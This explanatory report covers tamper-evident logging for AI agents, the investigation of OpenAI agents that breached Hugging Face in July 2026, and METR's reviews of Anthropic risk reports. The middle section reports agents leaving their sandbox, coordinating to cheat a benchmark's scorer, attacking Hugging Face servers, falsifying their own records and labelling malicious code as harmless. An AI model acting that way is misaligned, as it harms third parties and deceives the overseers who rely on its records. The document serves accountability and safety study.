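| Tool calls and results | The action the model proposed, the action that ran and its effects | Tool name, with hashes of the request and the response |
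| Outputs | The result of each action | Optional hash |
| Human approval | Approver, time and the text they saw | Referrals to a person; overrides are optional |
| Reasoning | Excluded | Optional hash |
| Time | Yes | Yes, and whether the entry came before, during or after the action |

With the Flight Recorder, an investigator could see that the day counter returned 21. Sharif's format bans raw inputs and outputs to protect privacy, so the charity would have to store that number in a separate system. Neither design requires a field for the underlying model. If the charity uses another company's model, a hash of the charity's own software won't change when that company updates the model.

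Bindschaedler and colleagues exclude the chain of thought because it varies between models, because it raises privacy and intellectual-property concerns, and because developers may forbid customers to log it. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026), another draft for the IETF, includes the full chain of thought where it is available, partly so that investigators can look for conflicts between an agent's reasoning and its actions.

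Sharif's optional hash is a useful compromise. If the charity later produces a chain of thought, the hash will show whether it is the original or a new one that staff got by asking the question again. This works only if someone kept the original, and with Claude, the charity could keep only Anthropic's encrypted copy.

Separate fields also make a long log easier to search. In a test by Bindschaedler and colleagues on artificial logs, a text search for the safety check on a destructive command returned 79 matches, only one of them relevant, while a search by field returned only that one. The researchers chose the queries themselves and compared their design with a plain log, so the advantage over commercial logging tools may be smaller.

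### How a hash chain exposes a change

A hash function turns data of any length into a code of fixed length. The same data always produce the same code, and even a tiny change almost certainly produces a different one. Both designs use the hash function SHA-256, whose codes are usually written as 64 characters.

In a hash chain, each entry stores the hash of the entry before it. A toy version that can be checked by hand calculates an entry's hash by adding the number in the entry to the previous hash, multiplying the sum by 37 and keeping the last three digits.

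| Entry | Number | Stored hash of previous entry | Calculation | Entry's own hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The government page gives landlords 30 days | 30 | 0 | 30 × 37 = 1,110 | 110 |
| 2. The day counter returns 21 days | 21 | 110 | 131 × 37 = 4,847 | 847 |
| 3. The agent sends 1 email | 1 | 847 | 848 × 37 = 31,376 | 376 |

Suppose someone at the charity changes the 21 to 41, so that a faulty day counter seems to have misled the agent. The auditor recalculates the chain:

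1. Entry 1 still gives 110, which matches the hash stored in entry 2.
2. Entry 2 now gives (41 + 110) × 37 = 5,587, so its hash is 587. Entry 3 stores 847, and the check fails.

With the toy function, it is easy to find different inputs that give the same hash. For example, changing the 21 to 1,021 still gives 847. With SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find a second input with the same hash.

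Even with a strong hash function, the chain has two weaknesses. First, if someone changes the last entry, no later entry contains a hash that would reveal the change. Second, someone who controls the whole log can repair the chain by replacing the 847 in entry 3 with 587. Every link then matches, but the hash of entry 3 becomes 756 instead of 376. An auditor would notice only if someone outside the charity had kept the 376.

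### Merkle trees and the outside copy

An auditor who has only the final hash of a chain needs every later entry to verify an early one. A Merkle tree makes this much quicker. The software hashes every entry, combines the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats this until a single top hash remains. In a log with eight entries, the tenant could verify entry 3 with three hashes from the charity:

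1. She hashes entry 3 and combines the result with the hash of entry 4, which gives the hash for entries 3 and 4.
2. She combines that with the hash for entries 1 and 2, which gives the hash for entries 1 to 4.
3. She combines that with the hash for entries 5 to 8. The result should equal the top hash.

Each time the log doubles, the proof needs one more hash. A million entries is about 20 doublings, so proving that one entry belongs to a log of that size takes about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. The tenant doesn't need to see anyone else's entries. *Right to History* (2026) cites earlier work in which a log of 80 million events needed only 3 KB of proof.

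The proof is reliable only if someone outside the charity also holds a copy of the top hash. Otherwise the charity can rewrite the log, build a new tree and present a new top hash. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling what agents may do, a complete rewrite can likewise be detected only by checking against a hash stored elsewhere. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) makes the same point about any log that stays under the operator's control.

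The charity could record the top hash with a time-stamping service, in a public log or on a blockchain, or just email it to its auditor every evening. Outsiders can't work out the log entries from the top hash, so confidentiality is a poor reason for not sharing it.

Certificate Transparency has used Merkle trees for years and, according to *Right to History*, now protects billions of certificates. Browsers use digital certificates to confirm that a website is genuine, and public logs record the certificates that authorities issue. Website owners can search these logs for certificates they never requested. A log's operator can also give a short proof that today's log contains all of yesterday's entries in the same order, which makes it hard to show different people different histories.

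Bindschaedler and colleagues tested each layer of protection by tampering at ten places in a log of 10,000 entries:

| Tampering | Caught by hash chain | Caught with Merkle trees added | Caught with outside copies added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleting an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swapping entries | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Keeping two versions of the log | 0% | 0% | 100% |

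The chain did not detect changes to the last entry, as expected. The perfect scores for Merkle trees hold only if the attacker leaves the earlier hashes alone. Without the outside copy, a charity that recalculated all of them would escape detection.

The time, storage and money required are hardly obstacles. The full system added about 48 millionths of a second per entry, and each entry took up 512 bytes. Bindschaedler and colleagues built a tree for every 100 entries and sent its top hash, linked to the previous one, to a public blockchain. They estimate that 100,000 entries would cost $6,885 on the main Ethereum network and $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. They recommend a public blockchain mainly for parties that have not agreed in advance on an outsider to trust, so the charity and its auditor probably don't need a public blockchain.

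### What an unaltered log leaves open

A successful check proves that an entry has not changed since the outside party received the hash. If the charity sends a hash every evening, its staff can still alter that day's entries before sending it.

The check doesn't prove that an entry was true when the software wrote it. If a fault in the day counter produced the 21, the log would preserve the wrong number. An attacker who takes over the agent's computer can also add false entries that fit the chain. Falsified records were part of the incident in which OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face.

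Sharif recommends that separate software with its own signing key keep the log for more trusted agents, to make false entries less likely. For high-risk systems, the format also requires one entry before and one after any action that changes something outside the agent. A log written only afterwards could show that a caseworker approved the email, but not that the agent waited for approval before sending it.

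Missing entries are harder to detect, because if the agent sends an email by a route that bypasses the recorder, there is nothing to hash. Bindschaedler and colleagues say explicitly that they do not promise a complete log, but they suggest that remote attestation of the software that handles tool calls would make such a bypass harder.

An auditor can look for gaps by comparing the log with records that the charity doesn't control. The landlord has the email, and the AI company's invoice shows how much the charity used the model. Certificate Transparency benefits from similar outside knowledge, because website owners know which certificates they requested. A good reason to let the tenant see her own entries is that she may be the only person who would notice that one of her messages is missing.

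An intact chain of thought can also still be unfaithful, and no hash would show it.

### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

The AI Act requires logs for high-risk systems. The charity's agent is probably not one of them, because housing advice is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. Credit scoring is on the list, so the duties would apply to a new system like the one that assessed the phone customer CK:

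| Article | Who has the duty | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | The provider, which develops the system or has it developed | Make sure the system can automatically record events throughout its lifetime |
| 19 | The provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26 | The deployer, which uses the system | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |

Other laws can change the retention period, and financial institutions keep their logs under the rules for their sector. If D&B runs the scoring model on its own servers, it will have most of the logs, and the phone company may have little more than the score.

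The Act gives a detailed list of what to log only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places. As Birkholz and colleagues summarise it, those logs must record the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. For credit scoring, Article 12 requires logging of events that help to identify risks and monitor the system, but it doesn't specify the fields.

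A competent authority can obtain the provider's logs by making a reasoned request. Under the European Union's 2026 amendments, bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can request records through the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. The AI Office takes over that role for many systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and it can inspect the company's premises, copy records and order the company to retain data. CK can't demand the logs under any of these three articles, so she would have to rely on her GDPR right to her own data.

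These duties don't apply yet. They start on 2 December 2027 for credit scoring and the other uses on the Act's list, as Article 86 does, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The exemption for older systems applies here too, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Sharif's draft still gives August 2026 as the starting date.

Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that Article 12 doesn't require cryptographic protection against tampering. Technical standards could add detail, but the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. For now, a company could plausibly plan to comply by keeping an ordinary log that its staff can edit.

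Six months is also short for a legal dispute. More than five years passed between the Austrian court's decision in CK's favour and the CJEU's ruling. Sharif and Birkholz and colleagues recommend keeping logs for 12 months, which would not have been enough either. It would make more sense to keep the entries behind any contested decision until the dispute is over.

### One log for several readers

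The Flight Recorder separates the structure of the log from its contents. The structure consists of entry numbers, times, tool names and hashes, and it remains readable. The software can encrypt the contents with a different key for each entry, so an auditor who is investigating three entries out of a thousand can receive three keys. The charity could use this method to give each reader a different view:

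| Reader | What they receive | What they can check |
|---|---|---|
| The tenant | Her messages, the agent's answers and the emails it sent for her | Whether the entries match what she wrote and received |
| A housing adviser | Her whole case, including the retrieved pages, the day count and any approval | Where the advice went wrong |
| An auditor | The structure of the whole log, and the key to any entry | Whether other cases contain the same mistake, and whether entry numbers are missing |

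All three can check their entries against the same top hash, so the charity can't give the tenant one version and the auditor another. Preece and colleagues wanted this kind of link between layers of explanation. The IETF's website also hosts a draft, *The Governance Audit Record (GAR) for Agentic AI Systems* (2026), which defines categories of auditor and a package of records for regulators.

The charity could still leave entries out of a case file. If the adviser receives nine entries, each with a valid proof, she can't tell from the proofs that there were 12. In Sharif's format, the last entry of each session should state how many entries the session contains, so the adviser should always ask for that entry.

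Each key opens a whole entry, so the software should log the tenant's question and the charity's confidential instructions separately. Otherwise, she couldn't see her question without also seeing the instructions.

The separation also depends on how the charity releases the keys. The software derives each entry's key from a key for the whole batch. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that someone who obtains the batch key, for example through a court order, can open every entry in it. With 100 entries in a batch, a dispute about one tenant could expose the affairs of dozens of others.

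### Privacy and deletion

A log can reveal personal information even if it leaves out the contents. If the charity's agent has a tool for finding domestic-violence shelters, someone who knows when a client contacted the charity could identify her from the tool's name and the time it was used.

Hashes can also reveal short or predictable information, although Sharif states that nobody can recover content from its hash. For example, there are only about 36,500 possible dates of birth in a century, and an ordinary computer can hash them all in under a second to find the match. The software can prevent this by adding a long random number to the content before hashing it and keeping that number as secret as the content.

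The GDPR gives people a right to have their personal data erased in some circumstances, but removing an entry breaks the chain. The designs handle this differently.

In *aiAuthZ*, the software deletes the encrypted contents and keeps the hashes. The chain still passes the check, and a new entry records the deletion. The charity could destroy the key instead, but in the Flight Recorder, anyone with the batch key can recreate the key for a deleted entry. The charity would therefore have to re-encrypt the other entries in the batch and then destroy the batch key too. The batch key comes from a master key, which would need similar treatment. Deleting the encrypted contents is simpler, provided the charity also deletes them from every backup.

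Sharif's format replaces the deleted entry with a "tombstone" that records when and why the entry was deleted. The next link no longer matches, so the tombstone also stores the original hash, and the checking software accepts the break. Someone could abuse this by deleting the embarrassing day count and giving data protection as the reason. The auditor would see that an entry was gone but could not read it, so they should compare the tombstones with the erasure requests that the charity actually received.

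Whether destroying keys satisfies the GDPR depends partly on whether the remaining data can still be linked to a person, so Bindschaedler and colleagues do not claim that it does. The right to erasure also has exceptions, including for data that a company must keep by law or needs for a legal claim. Once the AI Act's duties apply, a credit agency could rely on the exception for data it must keep by law for at least six months. The charity has no such duty, but it would have a good argument for keeping the entries about the landlord's case while his complaint could still lead to a claim.

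## The investigation of OpenAI's agents after the Hugging Face breach

In the summer of 2026, three outside investigators had a much larger task than the housing charity, which has to explain one email. They had to work out what about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents had done over several days, and some of the agents had falsified their own records. The investigators had unusually deep access and described its limits in detail, so readers can judge how far to trust their findings.

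### The incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing two models on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well AI can find and exploit weaknesses in software. Each agent was supposed to work in an isolated environment. According to OpenAI, agents began to reach the internet on 8 July, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, informed Hugging Face the next day and made the incident public on 21 July.

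Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that many of the agents had tasks that were accidentally impossible. The agents set up a shared message board to look for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents joined the board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack, mostly because they hoped to learn how the test's scoring program worked. They believed the program would check the records of their actions for cheating. OpenAI had not set up any such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting answers they had already worked out.

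### What the investigators could see

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, and by the end they had:

- about 1,300 transcripts, each a record of one agent's actions and its raw chain of thought;
- a copy of the main message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files;
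- conversations with nine OpenAI researchers;
- free use of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse all this.

The investigators had deep access to records of what the research model behind about 95% of the agents had done, but they could not run the model itself. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident, and said that its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators also could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they had to ask for data.

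OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions. The first six were which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions and whether they worked together. OpenAI added the seventh, whether ExploitGym had contributed to the behaviour.

OpenAI also set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the data came from 7 July or later. That left out the message boards that agents had used during training since May, and the agents' attack on OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The investigators did not examine how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well the safeguards worked or how OpenAI responded.

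The public therefore has only OpenAI's account of some important decisions. OpenAI writes that its staff traced a security alert to an ExploitGym test on 27 June and advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July, staff found that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal system, and testing resumed two days later. These admissions are fairly credible because they are unflattering, but no outsider checked whether OpenAI had left out anything worse.

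### Records that the agents falsified

At least 96 transcripts, roughly 7%, contain records that the agents falsified. All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious experiments. But their search missed some cases they already knew about, so the true share is probably higher, and skilful falsification would be harder to detect. Wijk and colleagues argue, reasonably, that if agents had managed to erase evidence on a large scale, there should also be signs of less successful attempts, but this argument does not verify the records.

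A tamper-evident log would only have preserved the false records, but it could have helped reveal changes to the message board. By 19 July, agents had administrator access to the system that stored the board, so they could have changed old messages before OpenAI copied it on 20 July. The investigators think significant changes are unlikely, partly because the agents had little reason to make them, but could not rule them out. The investigators could have checked for changes if someone outside OpenAI had kept a daily hash of the board.

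The agents do not seem to have manipulated their chains of thought. A search found no attempts to do so, and at least one agent doubted that anyone was recording its thoughts. OpenAI attested that it had not redacted the transcripts, and the investigators saw no sign that it had.

The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions. The investigators estimated these from moments when an agent saw a clock. To test the method, they hid known times and tried to predict them. The median error was about 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, but the worst was about nine hours off. The test also overrepresented stretches with many known times. The estimates are good enough to show how the attack developed over several days, but often not precise enough to show which of two agents had an idea first.

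### How the first selection of transcripts misled

For the first visit, OpenAI provided about 80 transcripts and part of the message board. During the visit, it added about 200 more transcripts and the full board, which arrived late on the last day. It had chosen the transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, which seems a sensible way to find relevant ones.

On their second visit, the investigators tested this selection. They picked 100 random messages from the board and tried to find the agent that wrote each one. Fifteen were about the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could trace only three of those to a transcript. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages about the attack and traced 25%. The selected transcripts therefore left out most of the agents' discussion of the attack.

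OpenAI then supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had, using a simple search for agents that had used the board. The investigators repeated their test on the enlarged set:

| Result for 100 random messages | Number |
|---|---|
| Found the agent and the action that wrote the message | 93 |
| Found the likely agent but not the action | 6 |
| Found neither | 1 |

One miss in 100 is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 5%. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board. The transcripts capture only a little over 90% of that activity, because most are missing small parts and some cut off early.

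The larger set changed the findings as well as the confidence in them. The word "PHASEONE" in the agents' messages turned out to be part of the name of an agent that was coordinating hundreds of others, not a stage of some project, as the investigators had assumed. They also learned only on the third visit that agents had falsified records. If they had published after the first two days, as originally planned, readers would have learned neither fact.

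Other auditors could use the same test whenever they have two sets of records that should overlap. The test is weaker here because both sets came from OpenAI. It also cannot detect an agent that took part in the attack but never posted on the board.

### Whether the stated reasons were the real ones

The agents' reasoning was often frank. One agent noted that the attack was outside its task, then wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A cover story would be unlikely to include such an admission.

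The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol classify why 100 agents joined the attack in its busiest hour. It classified 97 as interested in the scoring program, 89 as hoping to find solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 as wanting to help other agents. An agent could have several reasons. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications carefully.

The model's frankness about its reasons does not prove that those reasons caused the attack. A good test would be to put the same model in the same situation, tell it truthfully how OpenAI scored the tasks, and see whether it still attacked. The investigators could not run this test without the model.

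It is even harder to draw conclusions from what the agents did not write. The searches found few signs that agents had reasoned about hiding their actions from people rather than from automated checks, but models in the experiments with planted hints often failed to mention what had influenced them. At least one agent did act deceptively, by submitting malicious code to Hugging Face with a harmless-sounding description.

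The findings may not apply to other situations, because they mainly concern one model on one benchmark. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs are impossible to exploit in the intended way, and the investigators believe that this drove agents to look for ways to cheat. An ordinary customer's task is much less likely to be impossible. However, The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

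### An analyst that had taken part in the attack

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, far more than three people could read in six days, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. This used free credits worth about $400,000, a sum that could pay for an entire AAL-1 audit by Brundage and colleagues' estimate.

GPT-5.6 Sol also powered about 5% of the agents in the incident. Wijk and colleagues found that it made errors that a reasonable human researcher probably would not have made. It left a large amount of data out of a draft chart and, separately, invented differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. When it described the malicious code with the harmless label, it did not make clear that the label was deceptive. The investigators did not catch it lying, but were not confident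 they would have noticed.

This weakness affects some findings more than others. The number of messages on the board comes from searches for text patterns, and the investigators read many of the quoted passages themselves. But the estimate that 700 agents joined the attack and the finding that agents rarely thought about deceiving people both depend on GPT-5.6 Sol's classifications. A reader sympathetic to the agents could easily get the second finding wrong.

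It would have been safer to have a second model from another developer read the same transcripts. OpenAI might not want to send them to a competitor, but it could run a model with public weights on its own servers. The investigators could also have read a random sample of passages before seeing the AI's account of them, as a physician could choose a treatment before seeing an AI's recommendation.

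### What each reader received

| Reader | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | All its surviving records, and a private report with more than 100 excerpts of raw reasoning |
| The investigators | Raw transcripts, the message board and conversations with staff |
| Hugging Face | Its own logs of what reached its systems |
| The public | The investigators' report, with at most 30 raw excerpts, and OpenAI's own report |

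OpenAI limited the raw excerpts to protect its intellectual property, so the investigators paraphrased other passages, putting the paraphrases in curly brackets and marking words they were unsure of. Readers have to trust these paraphrases, as chatbot users have to trust reasoning summaries. But the paraphrases give readers more protection than a summary from the company's own software, because they were written by outsiders who had read the original.

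Fear of copying is a weak reason for the limit. A competitor would need far more than another 70 short passages to train a model, although a few might reveal something about OpenAI's methods.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except the general scope and terms of the investigation. It removed details about how the main model was trained and used, among other things. According to a statement at the top of the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions apart from what the text notes. The number of agents OpenAI launched remains unclear. The investigators write that there were "tens of thousands", while METR's president, Chris Painter, told a Senate hearing that there were about 10,000 (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*).

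OpenAI's own report covers matters that the investigators could not examine, such as the events in May and the damage to Hugging Face. According to OpenAI, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. The investigators did not see this report before publication, and checking its claims was not part of their task.

The two reports also differ in emphasis. OpenAI calls the agents' actions a byproduct of trying to solve the tests in its introduction, although it discusses cheating later. The investigators found that the agents had mostly been trying to fool the scoring program. Someone who read only OpenAI's introduction might think the agents had simply been too eager to do their job. The blogger thezvi (2026) found the investigators' report far more revealing, and complained in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The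 HuggingFace Hack* that OpenAI had mostly confirmed what people already knew and had reflected little on its own decisions.

### What Hugging Face's logs can confirm

Hugging Face had records that OpenAI did not control. It disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days.

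The two companies' records agree on when the attack ended. Hugging Face reports that it cut off access on 13 July, and OpenAI's transcripts show agents discovering at that time that their stolen credentials no longer worked. Either company's records could be wrong or altered, but both are unlikely to contain the same false date by accident.

A fuller comparison could help with problems that OpenAI's data alone cannot resolve:

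- If Hugging Face logged an action that appears in no transcript, either a transcript is missing or part of one is false.
- If a transcript shows a harmless command at the moment when Hugging Face's server received an attack, the agent may have falsified the record.
- The investigators write that one agent found two working Hugging Face credentials, while OpenAI counts 14. Hugging Face could check which accounts the agents actually used.

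This would take a lot of work, because the times in the transcripts are estimates and the agents sent some of their traffic through other companies' computers. Wijk and colleagues relied on the two companies' published timelines for some technical details of the attack, so their report does not independently confirm those details.

Hugging Face's logs cannot show why the agents attacked or what they did inside OpenAI. The agents gained administrator-level access to part of Hugging Face's systems, so those logs may need checking too. Agreement between the two companies' records is stronger evidence if each company saved its own before exchanging information with the other.

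### Criticism of the terms

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) called the outside investigation "incomplete and limited in scope". In September, Senator Josh Hawley opened a Senate inquiry. In a letter quoted by CyberScoop, he complained that the investigators "had limited visibility" into what led to the attack and what followed. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack* quotes his accusation that OpenAI "redacted many important details". Senator Richard Blumenthal separately asked OpenAI about restrictions on independent investigators, according to TechSpot. OpenAI responded that it had investigated extensively and published a detailed report.

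Hawley's charge about redactions and the investigators' assurance could both be true. A detail about how OpenAI trained the model may be very important to a senator who wants to know why the attack happened, even if it is unimportant to the seven agreed questions. The limits on the investigation's scope probably kept more from the public than the redactions did.

The investigators' independence is a harder question. METR took no payment, but it used OpenAI's free credits and depends on good relations with AI companies for access. Wijk and colleagues admit they knew they might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. OpenAI's feedback also led them to change the report's emphasis and tone. They stand by their substantive conclusions and praise OpenAI for bringing them in early, answering questions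 openly and sharing more data when asked.

The report partly supports the investigators' defence. It contains findings that embarrass OpenAI, and the investigators explain how OpenAI's first selection of transcripts fell short. But readers cannot tell which judgement calls favoured OpenAI. The investigators would not have faced this dilemma if OpenAI had been obliged to give them access, or if someone else had decided on the redactions.

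### Access after future incidents

Shortly before the first visit, METR had proposed how companies should handle such incidents. According to The Decoder, it wants them to log incidents systematically and have independent researchers lead, or at least review, investigations of the most serious ones. The access it asked for goes well beyond what the investigators got:

| METR's proposal | The investigation at OpenAI |
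|---|---|
| Run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | Could run GPT-5.6 Sol but not the main model |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct the incident | Nearly complete transcripts for the main period |
| Interviews with staff | Nine researchers |
| Search the training data for similar behaviour | Out of scope |
| Remove parts of the training data to see how the behaviour changes | Out of scope |
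| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site |

Interviews and complete transcripts help establish what happened, but investigators need access to the model and its training data to find out why it happened and whether OpenAI's remedies address the cause. METR accepts that a narrower investigation can come first, so that the public gets the basic facts sooner. By that standard, the work at OpenAI was a good first stage, and a fuller investigation should follow.

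Later evaluations may have better terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) expected METR's future work with Anthropic to follow different rules from those that governed their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

A second stage at OpenAI would depend on evidence that only OpenAI can preserve. The main model is encrypted, but investigators could still test it under secure conditions if OpenAI keeps both the model and the key. They would also need the training records and the transcripts from before 7 July and after 13 July. After a serious incident, a company should have to keep all such evidence until someone independent has decided what to examine, even if agreeing on who may see it takes months.

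## Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI, and what they may publish

The investigators went to OpenAI because of an incident, but outside evaluators also check AI companies' safety claims when there hasn't been one. In autumn 2026, some of them began to work inside the companies. They see material that the public does not, so readers have to decide how far to trust a statement such as "we read the hidden parts, and they don't change our conclusion". METR, the evaluation group that took part in the Hugging Face investigation, has made several such statements about Anthropic.

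### Four questions about five redactions

In early 2026, Anthropic wrote a report on whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage, for example by planting weaknesses in code or corrupting the training data of later models. Anthropic concluded that the risk of such sabotage causing a catastrophe was very low but not negligible. It removed five passages from the public version.

METR read the full text. It also received a draft of Anthropic's internal review of the report and answers to more than two dozen questions. In METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, published in March, the evaluators asked four questions about the redactions:

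| Question | METR's answer |
|---|---|
| Scope: what did Anthropic remove? | Five passages, four labelled as intellectual property and one as a matter of public safety |
| Justification: are the stated reasons right? | Mostly, but one "intellectual property" passage contained only commercially sensitive information, and the public safety label should have mentioned operational security too |
| Balance: do the redactions weigh Anthropic's interests fairly against the public's? | Yes, although Anthropic could publish some information from one passage at little cost |
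| Materiality: do the redactions matter to METR's disagreements with Anthropic? | The hidden text had no large influence on METR's conclusions |

METR (2025) had used the same questions in a pilot review of Anthropic's report on two earlier models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1.

Materiality is the most useful of the four for a reader who can't see the hidden text. METR's question covers only its disagreements with Anthropic, but its answer also covers any agreement that depends on hidden evidence. A reader deciding whether to feel reassured needs to know about both. METR also tried to mark each place where non-public information had affected its opinion.

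Readers who accept that answer can treat the public report as nearly the whole argument and judge it for themselves. For instance, Anthropic relied on a survey in which none of 16 employees believed the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher, even with better tools. METR pointed out that five of them had at first answered more positively and changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. The follow-up may have put pressure on them. Anthropic's public system card reports this, so a reader can check METR's criticism without special access.

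METR agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion but found significant problems with the reasoning behind it. METR was uncertain whether Anthropic's tests would have caught a model that was hiding harmful goals, partly because the model might recognise a test and behave well. It also wrote that it was more confident because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

### Evidence that was never in the report

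A redaction leaves a visible gap, but an omission does not. Some of what Anthropic told METR privately was in neither version of the report, and it changed METR's assessment more clearly than the five hidden passages did:

- Anthropic had scanned its training tasks for incentives to seek power. It told METR that the scan had failed on 4% of them and that people had done a basic check of those tasks. This and other details led METR to downgrade a significant issue to a minor one.
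- Anthropic had reported that the model was good at carrying out suspicious side tasks unnoticed. It then told METR that the experiment had flaws and that the model's true score was probably lower. METR became slightly less worried about this ability, but slightly more inclined to expect uncaught mistakes in Anthropic's other experiments.
- METR had criticised Anthropic for not analysing why the model refused safety research less often than earlier models. Anthropic privately explained the cause, and METR dropped the criticism.

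METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave out each of these items, so its four questions cover the five passages but not the rest of the private evidence. A company could pass such a review without redacting anything by keeping sensitive material out of the report from the start and supplying it only when the evaluator asks.

There is no sign that Anthropic did this to mislead anyone, but a later review shows why it matters. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report contained no specific redactions. The review still drew on non-public evidence, including Anthropic's answers to METR's earlier questions. The number of redactions is therefore a poor measure of how much the public is missing.

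Readers also need to know which version of a report the evaluator read. METR reviewed the 11 February version of the sabotage report, sent Anthropic a draft review on 25 February, and received a revised report on 3 March. The revision led METR to remove two significant issues and six minor ones. METR published both reviews but recommends the one of the February version, because that was the report it originally received. When METR published them, it still expected Anthropic to update the public version to match the March version in content, "though not necessarily in exact wording".

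For a time, METR's second review covered a revised text, while the public had only an earlier version with five passages removed. Comparing the two reviews shows how much an evaluator's questions can improve a report, but a reader can't tell whether METR read a given sentence.

The Merkle trees used for audit logs could solve this with little extra work. Anthropic would build one from the paragraphs of the full report and publish the top hash with the redacted version. METR would confirm that the top hash matched the text it had read. Anyone could then verify that the public paragraphs came from the reviewed report and see how many others Anthropic had withheld.

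### When the hidden evidence pointed the other way

Anthropic's next risk report, from August 2026, covered more powerful models. The public version, *Risk Report* (2026), includes an appendix on how Anthropic monitors what its models do inside the company. METR had already recommended in March that Anthropic monitor close to 100% of the use of its coding tool Claude Code, instead of 10%.

In October, Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed the part of the report on misalignment, the risk that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. They had the internal version, which included examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. Those examples led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their best guess was still that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. As the models improve, that reason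 will become less convincing and the quality of the monitoring will matter more.

In March, METR had told readers that they could more or less ignore the hidden text. This time it told them to lower their opinion of the monitoring, but couldn't show them why. Readers couldn't judge how far to lower it, whether the examples were typical, or whether another expert would have found them as worrying.

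Anthropic could have vetoed METR's review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. The examples still stayed hidden because Anthropic had already removed them from its own report.

In November, METR published its review of another part of the August report, on the risk that AI speeds up AI research too much for safety work to keep pace. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares what the public and METR could read about the speed-up:

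| Version | What Anthropic wrote |
|---|---|
| Public | AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
| Private | The central estimate was just under 2 and more likely too high than too low, but "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall" |

METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public statement was not false, since it matched Anthropic's central estimate, but it left out the uncertainty, so a reader would reasonably have thought Anthropic was sure.

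METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but judged that those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### An assessment with most of its evidence removed

METR published a larger study on the same day, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). This time the redactions were in METR's own document. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

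According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic for the study, from 12 August to 29 October, with a team equivalent to about 2.5 full-time employees. The team held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Brinsa adds that the access exceeded METR's expectations, although Anthropic could decline individual requests.

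METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The figures that METR could publish show how uncertain this is:

| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
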